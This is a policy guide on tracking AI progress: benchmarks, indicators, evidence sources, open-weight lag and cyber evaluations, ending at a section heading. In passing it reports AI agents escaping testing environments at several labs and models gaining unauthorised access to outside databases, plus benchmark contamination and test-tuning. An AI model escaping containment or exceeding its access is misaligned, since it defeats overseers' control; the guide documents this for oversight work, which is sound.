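# Tracking Rapid AI Progress for Policymakers: Indicators, Company Claims and Forecasts

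## What it means to follow AI progress, and why governments find it hard

Following AI progress means finding out what the most advanced artificial intelligence systems can do, how fast they are improving, and how sure anyone can be of either. Private companies build these general-purpose systems, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce software or carry out tasks on a computer. Officials need to know about them to decide, for example, whether a law needs changing or whether hospital networks need better defences, and they usually have to give advice before researchers have settled the matter.

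That advice can go out of date within months. Suppose a minister asked in 2026 whether an AI system could break into a company's computer network without human help. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. A fair answer then would have been "only against weak defences". That answer was out of date by December, after AISI had built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

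The minister needs what policy writers call situational awareness, which is a government's accurate and current picture of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods for decision-makers, uses the phrase in this sense. AI researchers also use it to mean a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as whether it is being tested. A government's picture is hard to keep both accurate and current, because careful measurement takes time and quick impressions are often wrong.

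### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not it has been released. The models that qualify change with each new generation, so a statement about "frontier models" needs a date.

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score depends on both the model and the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that the testers gave it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains on complex reasoning tasks when developers let a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The same model can therefore earn quite different scores, and a comparison between models means little unless the reader knows the setup used for each.

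Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so compute is a useful but incomplete early signal. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computation when models are being used.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the many numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model, which they can reach only through a company's servers. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released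 four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a government that learns of a dangerous ability when a closed model is released has perhaps half a year before that ability is available to anyone with enough hardware.

A company may also have built models that it has not released. Developers train and test a model, and may use it internally, before they offer it to customers, if they ever do. Public score tables mostly cover models that outsiders can use, so they give a lower bound on what exists. This gap matters more if models pose risks before release, and the AI Security Institute warned in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain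 advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists.

As of early December 2026, frontier models can break into a reasonably well-secured simulated network unaided, and the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study of California's frontier AI law, describes striking advances over the previous year in fields from mathematics to coding. It also reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) reports that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have escaped their testing environments at Anthropic, Meta,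 OpenAI and Google.

### Capability, use and social effect

What AI can do, how widely people use it and how it changes society are separate questions, but public debate often confuses them. Leading systems can pass law licensing exams, which is evidence of their capability but doesn't show how many law firms use them, for what work, or whether junior lawyers have more trouble finding jobs as a result.

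Capability, use and social effects each have their own kind of evidence and their own pace. Capability can jump on the day a developer finishes a new model. Use grows more slowly, because organisations have to buy the product, check it and rearrange work around it. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, when one third of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI. These figures count users without measuring how much they use AI, so a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot may be counted the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service. Social effects are the slowest to appear and the hardest to attribute. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more at the end of 2025, yet the early evidence showed no effect on overall employment. There were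 some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

Cyberattacks show how much the three can differ. AISI has measured what models can do on a simulated network, and security analysts have documented criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools. But Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point out that knowing AI helps with certain cyber tasks does not let anyone estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy. This is partly because pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap.

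People can mistake a high test score for proof that jobs are disappearing, or stable employment for proof that the models are weak. Anyone judging a claim about "AI progress" can start by asking which of these things the evidence measured.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their effects builds up slowly, so governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to harm. David Collingridge described the same problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that when a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its consequences, and by the time the consequences are clear, the technology has become hard to change.

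The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, states the dilemma in nearly the same terms as the California study and the article by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé. But these documents share contributors with one another and with the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the safety report, also worked on the California study, and Lee Tiedrich was one of the safety report's senior advisers. The four documents should therefore probably be counted as one well-argued position rather than four independent findings.

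Governments can also ease the dilemma by getting evidence sooner. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's transparency law as a way to do this, because companies disclose how they manage risks and public bodies check the claims, which gives later policymakers more evidence. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé recommend measures whose value depends less on forecasts, such as reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread. Better-defended hospital networks, for example, are worth having whether AI doubles the number of attacks or multiplies it by ten. Even with such measures in place, governments still need to know what a particular model can do to decide whether to restrict it.

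The *International AI Safety Report* is the most substantial attempt to give governments a common evidence base. World leaders commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers capabilities, risks and ways of managing them, but makes no policy recommendations. It presents four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. It treats a slowdown, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible.

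Its weakness is that the evidence stops at December 2025. Its finding that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour describes a generation of models that newer ones have since replaced. Interim updates to the series began in October 2025 because, as Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explained, the field moves too fast for a single yearly assessment. The UN panel's next annual report is not due until May 2027. Officials can rely on syntheses of this kind for concepts, categories of risk and the state of older debates, but they should look for newer evidence before accepting any statement about what AI cannot do.

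### Monitoring capacity inside government

Governments could address slow and patchy information by collecting their own. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made this case before most officials had heard of large language models. Jess Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, a company that such monitoring would cover. They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow.

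Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to show changes. They proposed that governments do both for AI products already on the market and for new capabilities in research. Their model for products was a 2019 exercise in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found marked differences in performance between demographic groups. They wanted tests like that to run continuously. For research, governments would follow publication counts, benchmark results, the size of datasets and the computing power behind new results. They would also assess how mature AI was in areas they cared about, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack. A surge of work on AI for cyberattacks, for instance, might prompt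 governments to spend more on defending against them. The suggested pilot projects included recording harm caused by AI, measuring adoption by sector, and estimating who controls the talent, data and computing power.

A fair amount of this now exists, but it is uneven. The UK set up AISI in November 2023, and ten other countries have created similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The OECD publishes adoption figures and runs a monitor of AI incidents. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Institutions have developed faster than the flow of information between them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries on six dimensions and places them furthest ahead on institutions and organisation,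 and behind on incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border warnings. Existing institutions are not secure either. The US counterpart of AISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Whittlestone and Clark foresaw that a government could also fail by funding a measurement body whose results never reach the people who make decisions. The UK seems to have avoided this on cyber risk. AISI designed its harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that advises British organisations on security. When the December results came out, the NCSC published a response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, and told organisations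 to reassess their resilience now.

The 2021 proposal states explicitly that governments would look at what was commercially available and would not seek more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. A monitoring body built to that design could track use, social effects and published research quite well, but it could not monitor unreleased models, which is a large gap by today's standards. AISI does test some models before release, but only with the companies' consent. *The Closing Window* goes much further than the 2021 proposal and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles.

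Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored their proposal, the information gap between companies and the state would widen, new products would surprise policymakers, and hurried lawmaking would follow. Governments partly adopted the proposal, so the prediction has not had a clean test. The gap has not closed, and Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé still list it in December 2026 among the causes of the evidence dilemma.

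### Two opposite errors

An official with imperfect information can overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Overestimating it can lead to rules and spending aimed at dangers that no available system poses, while underestimating it can leave a government unprepared for dangers that have already arrived, so being cautious does not mean leaning towards either.

It is easy to make the first mistake with the December cyber result. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and it warned that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards in place, as in public use. The result therefore does not show that any subscriber can now use the model to hack a company in an afternoon, as someone who read only the headline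 might conclude. The test also used a simulated network, so it does not give a success rate against real ones. The result is strong evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence of what attackers are currently doing.

The same test could have led an official into the second mistake. The AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into the simulated network. An official who knew only of those failures might have told hospitals that AI could not break into a network with stronger security controls. That advice would have been wrong, even though it was based on a careful government test, because the failures were evidence about only one model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the same network in every completed run.

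## Choosing what to track and whose evidence to use

Most of the hundreds of AI measurements an office could follow would never change what it does. Choosing among them is easier if officials start with the decisions they expect to face over the next year or two. For each decision, they can identify the disagreement about AI that it depends on and pick an observation whose result the two sides predict differently. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), a proposed framework for ministries, courts and regulators, gives monitoring the similarly practical purpose of detecting when new forms of harm, dependency or delegation become plausible.

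Suppose a health ministry must decide how quickly hospitals have to install security updates. Its advisers agree that the best closed models can break into a reasonably well-secured simulated network, but disagree about how soon criminals will be able to do the same with an open-weight model. Data on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones would help resolve that disagreement, but a new record on a mathematics test would not.

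Some decisions don't need an indicator. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the US research organisation RAND argues that governments should support research, infrastructure and training continuously, whatever they believe about the pace of AI. An office that accepts this can set its research budget without waiting for a measurement of AI progress.

### Three disagreements

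RAND's review covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It traces the disagreement about dates to three questions: whether current methods will keep scaling, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and whether AI will speed up its own development.

Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, citations of nonexistent papers, outdated facts and overconfident summaries, and then checked every reference. The three questions remain useful because they don't depend on any single citation, but an official should trace a figure to its original source before repeating it.

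Some researchers expect scaling current methods to be enough, because models have improved regularly as developers used more compute and data. Sceptics think these methods lack something that more compute will not supply, such as a grasp of cause and effect. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores do little to settle the disagreement. RAND suggests checking whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more improve on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps. If they remain unreliable in these areas despite far more compute, the sceptics' case gets stronger.

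How fast AI will spread through the economy is harder to settle. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but RAND found no visible effect in aggregate economic statistics. That is consistent with slow adoption, but also with the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy. Firms first have to reorganise around such a technology, and electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. People who expect AI to spread rapidly add that much more capable systems could overcome the obstacles to their own adoption, a claim that can't be tested with today's figures. A labour ministry may therefore have to act before it knows how fast AI will spread.

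If AI takes over more of AI research, progress might speed up within months, speed up gradually over years, or run into limits such as hardware and data. The most direct evidence would be the share of frontier research that AI carries out. But a larger share might not mean faster progress, because companies may need more automation to maintain their current pace. The companies also own the most informative records, such as logs of changes to their code.

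RAND turns these questions into five things to monitor:

| Domain | What to watch | Question it bears on | RAND's status entry, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Results on tests designed to defeat memorisation | Scaling | Expert level on some tests, well below it on more novel ones |
| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | Scaling | $100 million to $1 billion per frontier run |
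| Economic value | Productivity by skill level, adoption beyond pilots, national statistics | Spread | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics |
| Research automation | Share of AI research tasks that AI does, and its part in new research directions | AI speeding up its own development | Large reported productivity gains, with people still setting strategy |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of tests relevant to national security | Security decisions directly | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations unaided |

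The status column is already out of date. The entry on sensitive capabilities was accurate only until April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack. The entry on reasoning was doubtful from the start, because it places models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while another chapter reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85% there. An office that borrows the table should fill in this column itself and date every entry.

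### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the outcome an office cares about, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats capability tests as leading indicators because they show whether AI could do research tasks before companies hand those tasks over. Records of how researchers spend their time show what has happened in practice. A fall in the number of researchers would probably come later still.

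Leading indicators give more warning but also more false alarms. For example, a model may do well on a coding test and still save a company little time. Lagging indicators are more reliable, but useful only to an office that can still respond when they arrive. RAND suggests that labour policy can follow observed job losses and wage changes, but warns that retraining programmes and benefit systems take years to set up. If a ministry waits for the unemployment figures before it starts building them, they won't be ready in time.

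The same measurement can be a leading indicator for one purpose and a lagging indicator for another. A downloadable model that matches last spring's best closed model shows little new about what AI can do, but it gives policymakers early warning of what criminals may soon use.

Every indicator has faults, so an office needs several. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that relies more on AI for high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI-produced research also rises. Either change alone might be harmless, but together they suggest that human checking is falling behind. A set of indicators is also harder to game. A developer can tune a model for a well-known benchmark more easily than it can make outside tests, staffing and incident reports all show the same trend.

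The best indicator may not be available. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that some frontier companies voluntarily track how far they have automated their research, but that their reporting is incomplete and uneven. Chan and colleagues say outsiders can estimate researcher numbers and how computing power is used from public sources. An office that relies on such substitutes should write down what it would rather have measured, so that nobody later mistakes the substitute for that measure.

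### What different sources know

Using several indicators helps only if their errors differ, which depends on who produced them. Companies know the most about their own models and have the strongest reasons to present them well. RAND's review describes how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking, which differed substantially from the version people could download.

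Outside organisations have interests too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, built the FrontierMath test with money from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced the result for its o3 model.

The delay before evidence is published also varies. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Academic journals can take far longer. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers' forecasts did not appear in a journal until October 2025.

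News outlets report events quickly but can be slow to cover research. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), published on 9 August, reported a July finding from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An analyst who treated the two as separate evidence would have counted one measurement twice.

The delays below are typical rather than exact.

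| Source | What it tends to know first | Incentives | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents | Unreleased models and internal use | Win customers and investors, avoid regulation | Until the company chooses to publish, often at release |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | How models behave and fail under careful testing | Protect a reputation for rigour, keep companies' cooperation | Days to months |
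| Government evaluators, such as AISI and CAISI | Security-sensitive abilities, sometimes before release | Serve national priorities, keep companies' cooperation | Weeks to months, and some results stay confidential |
| Data trackers, such as Epoch AI | Trends across many models and companies | Keep funders, who may include AI companies | Days for new data, months for analysis |
| Academic papers | Flaws in methods, careful evidence of cause and effect | Publish something new | Months for preprints, up to two years or more for journals |
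| Forecasting groups, such as Metaculus | Shifts in informed opinion | Be accurate, but often within the same social circles as AI companies | Hours for live forecasts, months for surveys |
| News | Leaks, disputes, lawsuits and finances | Attract readers, publish first | Hours for events, sometimes weeks for research |
| Informed newsletters | Details buried in long documents | Keep subscribers, support the author's known views | Days |

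### How concentrated the public evidence is

A varied reading list can still rely on very few measurements. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public data up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight). The project began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones, but became an audit when the data could not support the forecast.

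The forecast needed both the training compute and the time horizon of each system. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Costa found both figures for only seven systems. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, while all 35 open-weight systems had an estimate. METR had measured time horizons for 26 of the closed systems but none of the open-weight ones. A smooth line from compute to ability may therefore rest on seven points. The gaps also partly follow companies' decisions about what to disclose, so they are not random.

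Costa also counted where the numbers came from. Of 71 quantitative findings, 52 (73.2%) came from a single programme, METR's time-horizon measurements. Only six came from peer-reviewed publications. To express the concentration, Costa used the Herfindahl index, which squares each source's share of the findings and adds the results. METR's share contributes 0.732², or about 0.536, and the other 15 sources add about 0.006 between them, which makes 0.542. Dividing one by the index gives the equivalent number of equally large sources:

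1 / 0.542 = 1.85

The record includes 16 sources, but it is more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half of it. METR's 52 results may all be right, but a flaw in its tasks or methods could affect all of them.

An analyst who joins results from two versions of a test into one trend line could also mistake part of the change in the test for progress in the models. Seven systems had results on both the older and newer versions of METR's measurement. Costa's estimate implies that a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, though the figure is uncertain with so few systems.

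The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose its systems partly for a planned comparison of compute with capability, so METR was bound to feature heavily. METR's 52 results also match 26 systems with two readings each, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. If each system counted once, METR's share would fall to 26 of 45 findings, or 58%, and the equivalent number of sources would rise to about 2.9. The figure of 1.85 therefore describes Costa's sample and can't be generalized to the whole field. Even with 2.9 equivalent sources, the evidence is much narrower than you would expect from a list of 16.

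An office can guard against this by recording who ran the measurement behind each finding.

### A worked indicator card

An indicator card puts on one page what an office measures, why, and what would change its mind. The health ministry's card might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How far do the best open-weight models trail the best closed models at cyberattack tasks? |
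| Decision | How quickly hospitals must install security updates |
| Definition | Months between the release of the leading open-weight model and the release of the earlier closed model whose cyber results it matches on the same tests |
| Sources | AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI, recorded separately |
| Frequency | Every three months, and whenever a new open-weight model takes the lead |
| Latest readings | 6–7 months (Epoch AI, October 2026); 4–7 months (AISI, July 2026); about 4 months (CAISI, July 2026) |
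| Known bias | Tuning for public tests and the omission of unreleased closed models make the gap look too short; limited effort to get the best from open-weight models makes it look slightly too long |
| Current view | Best estimate six months; hospitals should plan for four |
| Reading that would change the view | Two sources report less than three months: shorten the deadline. Two sources report more than nine months in two successive quarters: consider relaxing it |

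The ministry chooses its own thresholds and should set them before the next reading arrives. Keeping the estimate separate from the planning figure prevents caution about hospitals from distorting the ministry's assessment of AI.

The word "cyberattack" in the question matters because the gap between open-weight models and the frontier can differ by capability. CAISI judged that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months in general capability. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model matched a closed model released five months earlier. If the card were about "the AI gap", an official could cite either figure.

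For GLM-5.2, the two government bodies agreed more closely. CAISI found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. On AISI's simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, GLM-5.2 only matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI later found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2 on cyber tests. Because the lead can change like this, the card calls for an update whenever it does.

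The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on what counts as catching up and which tests are used. Epoch AI put the general gap at four months for January to May 2026, counting an open-weight model as level unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public tests. The ministry should therefore give extra weight to tests that developers have not seen.

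The most recent cyber result comes from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's work on the subject. The page lists an October study in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. This makes the time between a fix's release and its installation more dangerous for hospitals.

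All these readings describe the past. AISI warned that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. With a gap of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match those results between August and November. If the evaluators find in December that none has, the gap for those abilities is longer than seven months, and the ministry should raise its estimate.

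## Reading benchmark scores and combined capability indices

The lag on the ministry's card comes from benchmark scores, which depend on more than the model. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability until early 2026, shows how much a score can depend on the tester's choices. Its 500 problems are real faults that were reported and repaired in 12 open-source Python projects.

### How a tester produces a score

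The tester gives the model the project's code as it stood before the repair and a written description of the fault. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. The tester then runs checks that the model has not seen. Some fail on the original code and pass only if the fault is gone, while others confirm that the rest of the program still works. A problem counts as solved if every check passes, and the score is the share of problems solved.

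Evaluators carry out these steps differently. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. The model gets a command line, two file-editing tools, no internet access and a limit of two million tokens (fragments of words), not counting text it has already processed. Epoch AI also deletes each project's later history, where a model could look up the human repair. In February 2026, the group upgraded its test setup and retested important models. The same models scored significantly higher, so its main chart now leaves out the older results.

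Some of these choices matter little. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out 16 problems could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and probably by far less. Prompts can matter more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer supplied. CAISI also tends to report lower SWE-bench Verified scores than other evaluators, and thinks the likely reason is differences in prompts, software and token budgets.

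The number of attempts can change the answer to a policy question. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it completed the attack once. It is fair to say both that Kimi K3 can complete the attack and that it usually fails. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 10% is a rough estimate because it rests on one success in ten attempts, but for an official worried about patient attackers, the chance of at least one success matters more than the success rate per attempt.

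Finally, a person or a program must mark the answers. Automatic checks are cheap and consistent, but they can reject good work or accept bad work. CAISI uses an AI model to mark short answers on one science test. For GDPval, a test of professional tasks, OpenAI uses trained human reviewers, who cost much more.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this through MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. Once every leading model scored between 88% and 93%, the differences could have been noise, and companies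 stopped reporting MMLU scores.

A saturated test can make a weaker model look level with the best. On PUMaC 2024, a set of advanced school mathematics problems, all five models in CAISI's July comparison scored between 95% and 98%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, their scores ranged from 42% to 80%. An official who saw only the mathematics results could conclude that GLM-5.2 had caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored almost twice as high on PortBench.

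### Faulty questions and contamination in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, attributed the slowdown to the test rather than to limits in the models. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts remove bad problems from an earlier version.

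OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, so working repairs failed. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

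The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems fairly, the highest score a model could fairly reach would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about 3 more percentage points.

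Models could still pass some faulty problems if their training data included the test questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid here because the projects and their repairs are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced parts of the original descriptions or repairs. For one problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

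OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which is possible because some checks were too lenient and accepted incomplete work.

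Faults like these can therefore raise or lower a score. Models improved over the same period on tests that developers had not seen, such as PortBench, so the faults do not show that programming ability stood still. An analyst can keep old SWE-bench Verified results as a historical record but should not rely on small differences between recent ones.

### Training aimed at the test

A developer can keep the test questions out of its training data and still train heavily on similar ones. Researchers call this benchmaxxing, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* defines as focusing on test sets so much that real performance differs meaningfully from the scores. The usual sign is a drop on unfamiliar tests. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 16 points behind on PortBench. The wider gap is consistent with benchmaxxing but doesn't prove it, because PortBench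 tests rewriting programs, while SWE-bench Verified tests repairing them, and DeepSeek's model may be worse at rewriting.

Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading US models. CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, put the lag at eight months.

Even a sound, private test can measure something narrower than its name suggests. "SWE" stands for software engineering, but SWE-bench Verified covers repairs to existing Python projects. It does not test whether a model can work out what a customer needs or decide which features to drop. Lee points out that most AI benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, while much paid work is neither self-contained nor easy to verify.

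### The ARC-AGI series

Scores on the ARC-AGI tests, which are named after artificial general intelligence, have changed faster than almost any others. The ARC Prize Foundation designs the tests around puzzles that need little prior knowledge. It launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. That May, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3%. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

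ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them. Here the test setup made an enormous difference:

| Model | When | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best frontier models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 7.8% | – |
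| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The launch figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and gave the Claude figure in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

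In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The Decoder reported that OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over which method was right after OpenAI used similar features to test GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a standard setup.

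ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats how a model performs on the standard setup and how it performs on an adapted one as two legitimate questions, and the foundation now reports both results. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra there. An official who wants to know what a capable user could get out of the OpenAI model will learn more from the adapted result.

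The standard score also varied with computing effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at "max". It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, which is higher than at "low", so more effort did not always help. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win. The foundation calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks.

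Any statement that AI cannot do something needs both the date and the test setup. The claim "AI cannot solve unfamiliar games that ordinary people can" was a reasonable reading of the evidence in March 2026 but was wrong by September. A safer sentence for a briefing would have been "In March 2026, frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard test setup." That sentence remains true, and later readers can see from the date that they should look for newer results.

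### How an index combines benchmarks

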